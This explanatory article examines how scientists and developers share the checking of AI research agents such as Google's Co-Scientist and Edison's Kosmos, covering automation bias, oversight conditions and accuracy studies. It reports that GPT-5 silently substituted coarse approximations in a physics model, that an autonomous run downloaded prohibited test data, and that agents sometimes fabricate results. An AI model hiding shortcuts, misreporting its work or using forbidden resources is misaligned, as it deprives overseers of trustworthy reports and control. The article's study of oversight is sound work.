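# Scientist-in-the-loop AI tools: how users and developers share the checking of outputs

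## What it means to keep a scientist in the loop

A scientist-in-the-loop tool is an AI system for research designed so that a scientist sets the goal, can step in during the work, and decides whether to accept the result. The phrase is a variant of the older "human in the loop", and Google uses it for Co-Scientist, its system for generating hypotheses. Many such tools are research agents, which search papers, write and run code, and report results without a person choosing each step. These agents are built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

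Suppose a biologist gives an agent a dataset of gene activity in immune cells and asks which genes might drive an autoimmune disease. Overnight, the agent produces a forty-page report that names a gene, cites ninety papers and comes with several thousand lines of code. The biologist now has to decide which claims to believe, and can settle some of them within minutes by opening a cited paper. Others depend on a choice in the code that the report may not mention, such as which cells the agent discarded as damaged. Testing the most important claim, that the gene drives the disease, may take months of lab experiments. How much the biologist can check depends partly on their skill and time, and partly on what the agent's developers decided to record and show.

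### Where the scientist can act

The scientist can set the goal and perhaps correct the agent's plan at the start, step in at checkpoints where the work pauses or allows an interruption, and review the finished product at the end. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from two US national laboratories, sorts 19 representative research systems by the main channel through which human feedback enters. In three of them, feedback comes beforehand, as guidance on the plan. In nine it comes during the work, and in seven it comes after the task is over.

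Emami and colleagues say review at the end is inadequate because language models invent citations, and agents facing demanding tasks sometimes fabricate data or results. An early error of this kind affects every later step, and a polished report gives few signs of it. They want scientists to be able to step in at several levels of detail, down to the logs and the code, while there is still time to change course. In one of their case studies, a physicist was using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to build a simplified model of how burning spreads through fusion fuel. GPT-5 replaced full numerical solutions with coarse approximations without saying so. The physicist caught and rejected them, but someone reading only a final report would have had little reason to look for them.

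Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *DiscoveryAgent*, which describes a research system they built. They write that a scientist who appears only at the beginning and the end is left to review a mass of research in which they took little part. In their system, the agent tests one hypothesis by itself in each round, and the scientist selects, edits or replaces the next one between rounds. The system also saves its state as it goes. When an autonomous run downloaded test data that its instructions prohibited it from using, the team traced the download to a particular round, went back to an earlier saved state and ran the rest again under tighter restrictions.

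It is harder to show whether steering improves the science. Queen and colleagues compared a version steered by a machine-learning scientist with an autonomous one at predicting how mutations change a protein's function. The steered version's predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects (1 would be a perfect ordering), against 0.531 for the autonomous version. The gain was small, only one scientist did the steering, and the autonomous version already ranked third among 113 methods.

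Intervention also has drawbacks, which Emami and colleagues weigh against its benefits in a toy formula, U = CA − CD. U is the usefulness of a team of people and agents, CA is how far the team outperforms its best member working alone, and CD is the burden of working together, including the demands on the scientist's attention. They expect CD to far exceed CA where a program can verify the output automatically or where training data are abundant. Protein prediction comes close to that description, which may be why steering added so little there, but the biologist's open question about a gene and a disease doesn't fit it. Still, Emami and colleagues concede that studies have rarely found human-AI teams that outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. They also acknowledge the objection that measuring the benefit may take more resources than the benefit justifies, and reply that researchers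 can start with measures that need few resources and save full comparisons for promising cases.

Agents do not reliably stop when they need help. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, ten research tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Even when encouraged to use the tool, the agent asked only one question across all ten tasks. When told to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions, and its score fell to 0.24, from 0.39 without the tool. The agent received an automatic message in reply to its questions, so the drop doesn't show how much a real scientist's answers would have helped. The results do suggest that, for checkpoints to be useful, developers have to design them into the tool or scientists have to make a habit of interrupting.

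Some people reject the arrangement altogether. An opinion article in Newsday argues that science should build tools that help researchers do what they cannot do alone, and that it does not need autonomous tools with people checking their output.

### Four duties, two parties

"Checking the AI" covers four jobs that are easy to confuse. In the biologist's laboratory, someone has to choose the tool, which includes deciding whether an AI system suits the work at all. Validating the tool means testing whether it performs well enough on this kind of task before relying on it. Verifying means checking whether the claims in each output are correct. Finally, someone has to answer for the published result by explaining it, correcting it, and taking the consequences if it is wrong. The head of the laboratory may choose the tool, a data analyst may validate it and a doctoral student may verify the report,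 while all the authors answer for the paper.

Validation and verification are the two terms people most often confuse. If validation tests show that 95 per cent of an agent's statements are correct, a report with 200 statements will contain about ten errors, but only verification of that report can find them. One correct report also does not validate a tool, because the next question may be of a kind the tool handles badly.

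Skipping validation can cause problems even when a tool is advertised for the exact job at hand. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review of research-ethics applications* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites a preliminary review of 42 chatbot applications meant to help scientists apply to ethics boards. Only four had any training specific to that purpose. Five could describe what such a board does, which research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires. A careful researcher could correct a draft from one of the 37 that could not, line by line, but would do better to choose a different tool.

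The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an association of data protection authorities, has a similar view of automated decisions about people. It says that human oversight does not adequately remedy a badly designed or misapplied system, and that the organisation using the system must determine whether AI is appropriate and whether the chosen system will be effective in its setting. Unlike the other duties, accountability falls on people even if nobody has carried out the rest. Hosseini and colleagues want humans in charge so that someone can be held accountable, since software has no legal or moral standing.

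The user is the scientist, team or laboratory that picks a tool and relies on its output. The developer is the company, institute or group that builds the tool and decides what the tool shows about its own work. One group can be both. *DiscoveryAgent* lists authors from an astrophysics institute and a genomics institute, the kind of scientists the system is for. Such a group has no knowledge gap between developer and user, but it also has no outsider checking its tests.

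When the user and the developer are separate, each knows things the other needs. The developer knows which tests the tool has been through, where it failed, and how many runs came before the one in the demonstration. Much of this stays private. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code. Only 38 per cent had released the execution traces, which record what the agent did, or the random seeds, the starting numbers that allow someone to repeat a run. The same share reported any method for checking whether a finding was new. The sample is small and consists mostly of systems that do research on AI, a field where sharing code is customary, so other fields may well disclose less.

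The user knows things about the data, the field and the stakes that developers cannot fully test for in advance. A biologist, for example, may remember that one batch of samples thawed in transit, or that a popular antibody also binds a second protein. The biologist also knows whether the result will lead to an inexpensive follow-up experiment or a clinical trial.

Information supplied with a tool's output can change what users do. In a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic light rating for each piece of advice, produced by three other language models. These physicians scored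 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial could not separate the effects of the two.

### Why a person's presence is not yet a check

The physicians in that trial needed help because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of resulting error. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The biologist might overlook a missing control experiment that the system's report never mentions, or accept a wrong gene that it names in confident terms.

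Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. The review cautions against applying these figures to practice because the researchers simulated the product. Even so, experience only reduced the effect, which is a concern for laboratories that rely on senior staff to notice errors.

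Training in AI does not seem to remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to ignore the AI's advice, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than the control group, whose advice was error-free. That good advice may have raised the control group's scores, so the gap mixes the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

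Adding more people does not guarantee that someone will catch the problems. Hosseini and colleagues point to AI-assisted papers that journals published and later retracted, even though authors, editors, peer reviewers and copyeditors had all handled them.

### What a working check needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that to reduce risk, a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to keep paying attention), and fitting intentions. Applied to research, this yields four minimum conditions. Knowledge requires both competence, which the checker brings, and access to the evidence, which the tool supplies. Sustained attention requires time, and the power to change the outcome becomes the power to reject an output.

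People who check AI outputs need competence in the specific matter they are checking. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. These workers were not scientists, but the pattern is relevant to any laboratory that gives the checking to whoever is free, because a novice is more likely to catch a typing error than a flawed method. The EU's AI Act makes exceptions for research and so serves only as a comparison, but it places the duty to provide competent oversight on users. According to the text reproduced in Eduverse's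 *Obligations of providers and deployers*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Scientists can also lose competence if they hand over too much of the work.

Scientists need time to check outputs mainly because there is so much to check. Nobody reads several thousand lines of code in an hour. Hosseini and colleagues regard manual checking as still the most reliable method, but so slow that it could cancel out the time the tool saved. It is unclear whether hurry also makes people more credulous; *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings as conflicting and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Time will always be short, so it matters which outputs scientists check most closely. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a tool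 for directing scientists' attention to the AI-written papers and claims most likely to be important or faulty. The EU's data protection supervisor, in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions (EDPS (2026)), advises matching the strictness of oversight to the risk. The biologist might reasonably skim most of the ninety citations and spend the day on the two analyses that the next experiment depends on.

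The developer largely controls what evidence users can see. If the tool returns only prose, even a competent biologist with plenty of time cannot find out which cells the agent discarded. Code alone may not be enough. In a small test by Queen and colleagues, with four people in each group, reviewers who could question an AI auditor with access to the full trace found far more planted errors than reviewers who had only the paper and the code.

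Sterz and colleagues warn that the power to reject can be a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody acts on the overseer's decisions. In *The Design Space of Recent AI-assisted Research Tools*, Ye, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at 13 research tools and found that most gave users little ability to turn off the AI's suggestions. One exception was SenseMate, a tool for analysing interviews and other texts, which hides its suggestions until the user asks for them. The AI Act's *Article 14* (European Commission) similarly requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system. In a laboratory, the obstacle is often rank. A doctoral student may be able to click "reject" but not be free to reject the result if their supervisor has already presented the gene at a conference.

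Fitting intentions, the remaining item on Sterz and colleagues' list, are harder to turn into a condition that can be inspected. Financial incentives do not obviously produce them. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers the chance of a bonus for accuracy, and it made no consistent difference, though workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts. Scientists also usually have a stake in the answer. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, observes that opaque models make it easier to accept a wrong conclusion, particularly one that matches the researcher's hypothesis. If the biologist has spent five years arguing for the gene that the report names, a colleague who has not may be the better person to check the report.

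## Google's Co-Scientist: the scientist steers and decides

A scientist gives Google's Co-Scientist a goal in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses, with the reasoning behind them and suggested ways to test them. Its makers say they built it for a "scientist-in-the-loop" approach.

Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, introduced Co-Scientist on 19 February 2025 as a virtual collaborator built on Gemini 2.0, a Google language model. A preprint with the technical details came out the same month. The peer-reviewed article, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, appeared in Nature on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia. On the same day, a paper about Robin, a rival system from the research organisation FutureHouse, came out and Google invited individual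 researchers to register for access to Co-Scientist. The name causes some confusion with Coscientist, a 2023 system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on another AI system for designing experiments, distinguishes the two.

### From a research goal to a list of hypotheses

Co-Scientist consists of several agents, each of them Gemini in a different role. Google DeepMind's blog post *Co-Scientist* (2026) groups six of them into three phases: generating, debating and evolving ideas. A seventh, the supervisor, breaks the scientist's goal into tasks and runs the others in parallel.

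The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes the first hypotheses. The Proximity agent groups similar ones together so that the search does not produce many versions of one idea. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, as a peer reviewer would. Its most thorough review splits a hypothesis into its underlying assumptions and examines each one separately. For the biologist with the immune-cell data, a hypothesis that a certain gene drives the disease might assume that the gene is active in the right cells, that it switches on before symptoms appear, and that blocking it would not simply activate a related gene. If any of these assumptions is false, the hypothesis may fail even if the rest of it reads well.

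The Ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, and the Evolution agent rewrites or combines the ones that do well. It enters each revision as a new competitor and keeps the original, so a bad revision does not replace a better idea. Finally, the Meta-review agent looks for patterns across the reviews and debates. If reviewers keep finding the same weakness, it adds that observation to the other agents' instructions, without retraining Gemini. It also writes the research proposal that the scientist reads.

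### Where the scientist comes in

At the start, the scientist states the goal and can add preferences, limits on the experiments and other requirements. For one of the leukaemia tests, the request was for an existing drug that might stop the cancer cells multiplying, and for concentrations that a laboratory could test. Requests this specific rule out many proposals that would be interesting but useless to the laboratory.

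While the system works, a scientist can add their own hypothesis, which then competes with the system's, or review one of the system's hypotheses. They can also discuss the research with the system in a chat window and redirect it. The biologist could tell it that a batch of samples had thawed in transit, which it could not find out by searching the literature.

The scientist alone makes the final decision, because a hypothesis has no effect until somebody agrees to spend money and laboratory time on it. Co-Scientist therefore lets scientists step in before, during and after the work, the three points that Emami and colleagues describe. Stepping in during the work is optional, and a scientist who doesn't is left with the review at the end that Emami and colleagues consider inadequate.

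### The tournament

Co-Scientist can explore thousands of research directions, far more than a person could read about. To choose among them, it ranks hypotheses using Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. In each match, Gemini compares two hypotheses and picks a winner. It compares the strongest hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns and weaker ones in a single quick comparison, which leaves more computation for judging the strongest.

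A new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. Suppose that hypothesis A plays hypothesis B, and let A and B also stand for their ratings. The formula for A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

and after the match, A's new rating is

A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K controls how far a single match can move a rating.

Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is matched against an established one rated 1400. The 200-point difference gives the new hypothesis an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24, so it should win roughly one match in four. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a win adds 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, raising it to 1224 and lowering its opponent to 1376. If it loses, as expected, it drops only about 8 points, to 1192. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and after enough matches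 the ratings settle into an order.

### Is a high rating evidence that a hypothesis is true?

A language model decides who wins each match in Co-Scientist's tournament, whereas in chess the rules decide. *Model Discovery Agent* contrasts this with its own method, which relies on a posterior, a probability calculated from experimental data. Elo ratings are also purely relative, so one hypothesis finishes first even if every hypothesis in the pool is wrong.

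Gemini generates the hypotheses, critiques them, produces both sides of the debates and picks the winners. If the published literature leans towards a mistaken belief, that bias can therefore affect every step. Further rounds of debate will not necessarily expose the mistake, but a human colleague trained in a different laboratory might notice it.

Google's team tested whether the ratings were related to correctness. In the 2025 version of the work, they ran the system on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Answers with higher ratings tended to be right more often, and taking the top-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4 per cent. The ratings therefore carry some information, but these questions already had known answers, unlike a hypothesis worth testing. The team also asked experts to judge the system's output on 11 open research goals.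 On five-point scales, the experts gave it average scores of 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. They found the ideas fairly interesting, but these scores do not measure whether the ideas were correct.

Suppose that one in ten of the system's hypotheses on some topic is true, and that a true hypothesis is three times as likely as a false one to be rated highly enough to reach the top of the list. The odds that a top-ranked hypothesis is true would then rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. That would help a laboratory choose what to test first, but it would be a very poor reason to believe the result without testing it. The factor of three is invented. To measure the real one, a team would have to run lab tests on some low-ranked hypotheses as well as the high-ranked ones, in the research field where they want to use the tool.

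Google DeepMind says that most of Co-Scientist's computation goes to verifying hypotheses by checking claims against the literature and databases such as ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and UniProt (proteins). These checks can catch a claim that contradicts a published finding, but they are weaker where the relevant evidence was never published. If four laboratories have tried a drug without success and published nothing, for example, the system will find only the papers that make the drug look promising. According to Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, the Nature papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both list better access to negative and unpublished results as a priority, along with better fact-checking against experimental databases.

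### The laboratory tests

#### Leukaemia drugs

The first set of experiments looked for existing drugs that could treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Finding a new use for an existing drug, known as drug repurposing, can save years because doctors already know a good deal about the drug's safety. According to slides from Google Cloud (2026), Google's business computing arm, Co-Scientist wrote proposals in the style of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and expert oncologists reviewed them and selected some to test in the laboratory.

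The experiments measured how well each drug reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. The usual measure is the IC50, the concentration at which a drug halves the effect under study, so a lower number means a more potent drug. One of the better results in the 2025 work came from KIRA6, which was potent in one line of leukaemia cells, with an IC50 of about 13 nanomolar. However, KIRA6 is a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

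*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out physical experiments, gives a cautious account of the published leukaemia tests. The tests covered single drugs and combinations, all in cell lines, and expert scientists guided the work and decided which experiments to run first. Co-Scientist's developers call the tests an initial step. The results support the specific hypotheses tested, but they do not show that the software can run experiments or that any of the drugs would help a patient. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish but fail later because they also harm healthy cells or never reach the tumour in large enough amounts.

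The success rate also reflects the oncologists' part in selecting the drugs. If a system proposes thirty drugs and specialists discard twenty-five that look unpromising or impractical, the results for the remaining five depend on the specialists as much as on the system. A laboratory without such specialists should expect to do worse with the same list. The discarded proposals matter to prospective users because they show how much filtering the tool requires.

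#### Liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes might contribute to liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to organ failure. Epigenetic changes are chemical changes to DNA, or to the proteins that package it, that alter which genes are active without altering the genetic sequence. The system proposed three types of epigenetic modifier as targets and named existing drugs that act on them. The laboratory tested the drugs on organoids, small clusters of human cells that grow to resemble liver tissue.

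Drugs aimed at two of the three targets reduced the scarring, and drugs aimed at the third did not. Peltz had also picked two drugs himself for comparison, and neither worked. This result is encouraging for the system, but with only five picks and one scientist making the human ones, a repeat could easily go the other way. The Google Cloud slides, which list the work's publication in *Advanced Science*, report only that experiments validated the hypotheses and don't mention that drugs aimed at the third target failed.

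The slides also call the three modifiers novel. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, objected in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis. Both descriptions could be partly right, because a drug may be known to reduce scarring in other tissues or in animals before anyone tests it in human liver organoids. But a user who wants new ideas has to know whether the developer means new as a treatment for fibrosis or only new in these organoids, and finding out takes a specialist and a literature search.

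#### Genes that move between bacteria

The bacterial test was different because the scientists already had the answer. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and can spread to other cells. To travel, a cf-PICI builds a protein shell like a virus's, but it does not build the tail that a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) uses to attach to a cell. The group wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had ended up in different species of bacteria. In experiments they had not yet published, they found that the shells pick up tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets the cf-PICI enter different hosts.

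The scientists asked Co-Scientist the question without telling it the result. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the top one was theirs. The group had spent years on the problem, but much of that time went on experiments, which Co-Scientist did not do, though reports at the time compared those years with its two days.

People then disagreed over how much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 Penadés's group had published evidence that cf-PICIs spread by taking tails from phages, and Co-Scientist had that paper to work from. The remaining step was to recognize that tails from different phages would carry the same DNA into different species. Penadés has acknowledged that the pieces had all been published, in different places, and credits the system with putting them together. Combining scattered findings is useful, and scientists often fail to do it, but it is a smaller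 achievement than finding the mechanism without such a lead. The team also chose this question because they knew the answer, and a single question cannot show how often the system would succeed with others.

Penadés said that the other four hypotheses all made sense and that his group had never considered one of them, which it went on to study. His team could recognise the right answer because they had already done the experiments. A group that had not done them would have had to work out which of the five sensible explanations was true.

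All of these tests came from people involved in the project. Google DeepMind names Peltz, Penadés and Costa among its key contributors. Their involvement meant that specialists posed the questions and ran the experiments. But the published successes therefore come from people who knew the system well and had unusual access to its developers, advantages that an ordinary laboratory will not have.

### From hypotheses to a reactor

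In August 2026, a Google team extended Co-Scientist beyond hypotheses. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also plans experiments, works with laboratory equipment and writes papers. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes this as a move from reasoning about hypotheses towards physical experiments, through protocols a laboratory can follow and code a machine can run.

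The main test used a semi-automated chemical vapour deposition reactor, in which gases react on a hot surface and leave a thin layer of solid material. The goal was to make MXenes more safely. These materials are a few atoms thick, and manufacturers usually produce them by etching with hazardous chemicals. Co-Scientist designed a recipe with safer starting materials, and the experiment produced a layered material that resembled the intended MXene in important respects. Schmidgall and colleagues say they need further experiments to confirm its atomic structure.

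The study's summary describes progress towards "closed-loop" systems, in which the results of one experiment feed into the design of the next. The amount of human work varied widely by field. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised a report by The Decoder, people led the materials work, shared the biology work with the system and left the computer science to it. The MXene recipe took 25 rounds of human feedback, so the software alone should not be credited with the result.

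Other results came more easily. Co-Scientist adapted recipes for three single-layer semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment, and all three grew at the first attempt. In biology, the system predicted from a few images how engineered *E. coli* would spread across a surface at different doses of a chemical trigger, and its predictions matched the laboratory's unpublished measurements. In computer science, working by itself, it found a method of organising a language model's work that beat six leading models on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Physicians who did not know which system had written each answer also judged that the method reduced potential harm.

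The system had the most freedom where checking was quickest. A computer can score thousands of answers in an afternoon, whereas a materials scientist may need weeks with specialised instruments to determine the structure of one sample. This fits Emami and colleagues' expectation that human involvement adds least where a program can verify the output.

In the same study, thirty experts wrote 450 reviews of papers that the system had generated from start to finish. The experts didn't know which version of the system had written each paper. Adding Google's "reliability modules", extra components meant to catch problems, reduced hallucination and plagiarism. This is evidence that developers can remove some errors before users see them. Users still have to find the remaining errors, which may be harder to spot once the obvious ones are gone.

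A separate Google prototype shows why physical experiments need the same care as written ones. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes agents that design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and use the results to plan the next round. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found a better molecule. Controls, which are comparison samples that reveal a misleading signal, showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the controls, it would have based all its later work on a false result supported by real laboratory data. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot.

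*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* separates responsibility for proposing an experiment, carrying it out and confirming the result, a distinction that applies to all of these projects. A system can propose an experiment well and carry it out adequately without anyone having confirmed the result, which is roughly the case for the MXene recipe.

### What Google checks and what it leaves to users

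Google takes responsibility for preventing misuse and for the checks inside the system, which include the reviews, the searches and the tournament. Google DeepMind reports internal and external safety evaluations, as well as independent evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In one early test, the team gave the system 1,200 dangerous research goals on 40 topics, and it rejected all of them. Google then built classifiers, programs that flag unethical goals and limit the release of unsafe information. Only the developer can guard against misuse, because users who intend harm won't check their own requests. But these tests only cover whether the system will help with something harmful, so a system that passes them all could still lead a laboratory to spend a year studying the wrong gene.

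The user is responsible for that second kind of failure. Google DeepMind ends its post by saying that Co-Scientist does not replace scientific or clinical expertise and that "users are responsible for any decisions they make using the outputs". This is a reasonable rule for decisions, because only the laboratory's scientists know what they will do with a hypothesis, and they still answer for what they publish.

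The notice is less satisfactory as a way to divide the checking between Google and its users. A laboratory deciding how far to trust a ranking needs to know how often highly ranked hypotheses have failed in its own field, how many proposals specialists rejected before the successful experiments, and how the system performs for people who did not help build it. Google is much better placed to collect those figures than any one laboratory. A user can open a cited paper and judge whether an argument is coherent, but cannot work out the tool's failure rate from a handful of runs.

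According to Google Cloud's documentation for business customers, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, each successful run creates one log entry, which includes who started the run, when it started and how long it took. These entries help a laboratory's managers track who is using the system, but they do little to help a biologist find out why one hypothesis beat another, or whether the winning argument depended on a paper that has since turned out to be wrong.

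### Should scientists be the ones who verify?

In a Newsday article, Mohammad Hosseini, who teaches preventive medicine at Northwestern University, rejects autonomous research tools. He argues that a human in the loop of such a system becomes an add-on to work that should have people at its centre. He would instead put AI in the loop, to verify and strengthen science that people have produced.

Hosseini says that people who claim autonomous tools make research cheaper often leave out the expense of paying humans to oversee the process and verify the results, and of redoing work when errors get through. With Co-Scientist, for example, a list of hypotheses that takes two days to generate can take a laboratory months to test. Hosseini also fears that when nobody can see how a system reached a result, scientists will report outcomes and have little to say about the process, although the public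 needs to hear about uncertainties and limitations to trust science. He expects AI developers and whoever controls the infrastructure to benefit most.

Hosseini does not name Co-Scientist, and its developers would say the description does not fit. According to Nature Asia, the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both emphasise that they designed their systems to collaborate with researchers, with a scientist always in the loop. This answers the charge that the systems push people out, but it does not really answer Hosseini's complaint about what people do once they are in the loop, since a scientist can be present throughout and still spend the day sorting through a machine's ideas instead of developing their own.

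The objection applies to some uses of Co-Scientist more than others. If the biologist asks for hypotheses and works down the list, they are doing the job that Hosseini warns about. They can also enter their own hypothesis, use the Reflection agent to criticize its assumptions, and design a better experiment in response. This second use comes close to what Hosseini recommends. The biologist would still have to check the criticism, since a language model can invent a flaw as easily as a finding, but the criticism would concern an idea they understand thoroughly.

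## Kosmos: every statement linked to its source

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses a scientist's dataset for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which every statement links to the code or paper behind it. A user who doubts a statement can at least open its source, whereas a Co-Scientist user may struggle to find out why one hypothesis beat another.

Edison is a commercial spin-off of FutureHouse, which built Robin. Robin alternated between searching the literature and analysing data, mainly to find drugs. In its main test, it looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin proposed the hypotheses and experiments, human scientists did the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the data before suggesting what to test next. This led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which helped retinal cells in a dish clear away debris.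 Kosmos works on data that people have already collected and has no laboratory stage of this kind.

### From a dataset to a linked report

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *Kosmos*. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes, and Kosmos works in cycles. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks in parallel, using one agent to write and run analysis code and another to search for and read papers. It adds summaries of the results to a structured record, which the developers call a world model, and uses this record to choose the next tasks. Language models lose coherence over very long jobs, and the record lets a result from the first hour shape an analysis in the tenth.

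An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, involving about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes up three or four discoveries. Each statement cites either a publication or a Jupyter notebook, a file that stores code with its output.

Mitchener and colleagues call this arrangement "scientist-in-the-loop", meaning that people prepare the data at the start and evaluate the results at the end. Scientists could not step in between cycles in the original version.

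The people behind the published results did more than that. For a run on solar cells, they warned Kosmos in the instructions that it had previously miscalculated one measure of the cells' performance, and told it to use a table of correct values by default. For a run on Alzheimer's disease, the researchers compared reports from the 8th and 35th cycles, preferred the earlier one, and wrote new titles and summaries before Kosmos produced the final report. In three of the seven projects, preliminary runs gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data. New users will probably need to do some of this work too.

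### The accuracy study

To find out how often the statements are right, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 of them from three reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, came from the literature, or interpreted or combined results. The instructions to evaluators describe the statements as a random sample, but the team had chosen the reports.

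The evaluators were expert scientists. The paper calls them independent but doesn't give their number. Its list of contributions credits ten co-authors, one of them from Edison, with evaluating Kosmos's output, but doesn't specify whether any of them rated these statements.

Each evaluator received the report and the dataset, but not the code or papers behind the statements, and had instructions not to use the links. The task depended on the kind of statement:

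- For data analysis, the evaluator wrote a fresh analysis in Python and marked the statement as supported if its central idea held, even if the numbers differed a little.
- For literature, the evaluator searched for evidence. A statement could pass if some parts had support and others were inconclusive, but not if any part was obviously wrong.
- For interpretation, the evaluator did no analysis and judged only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from the report and a summary of the context, which they had to assume was correct.

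Evaluators could also answer "unsure". If they did so because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the team clarified it or added information, then asked for a definite verdict.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Mitchener and colleagues give the total of 102 and the percentages, but not the counts for each kind. The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit all four percentages.

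The percentages are rough because there are so few statements. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 36 to 77 per cent for interpretation and about 74 to 92 per cent for data analysis. These ranges are probably too narrow, because statements from the same report can share a mistake. The chance to clarify unclear statements may also have made Kosmos look more accurate than it would to an ordinary user, who has to work with the original wording.

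More importantly, the study did not test the links. The team hid the sources from evaluators, which gave a fairer measure of whether each statement was true but no measure of whether the linked notebook or paper supported it. Nor did anyone measure how much faster or better scientists check a report with the links.

### Why interpretation fails more often than calculation

In one of the refuted data-analysis statements, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two measurements in mice. The evaluator reran the analysis, found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the animals. The error is serious, but anyone with the dataset and some programming skill can find it, because the calculation has a right answer.

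A refuted interpretation from the same project was harder to settle. Kosmos calculated that one group of fats made up 31.0 per cent of the total in the brains of cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in mice kept warm, and concluded that the brain was remodelling its membranes to adapt to the cold. The evaluator was not convinced that such a small difference would affect how a membrane works, and pointed out that untreated mice fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. Because the calculation was correct, the evaluator could reject the conclusion only by knowing how membranes behave and what else could explain the figures.

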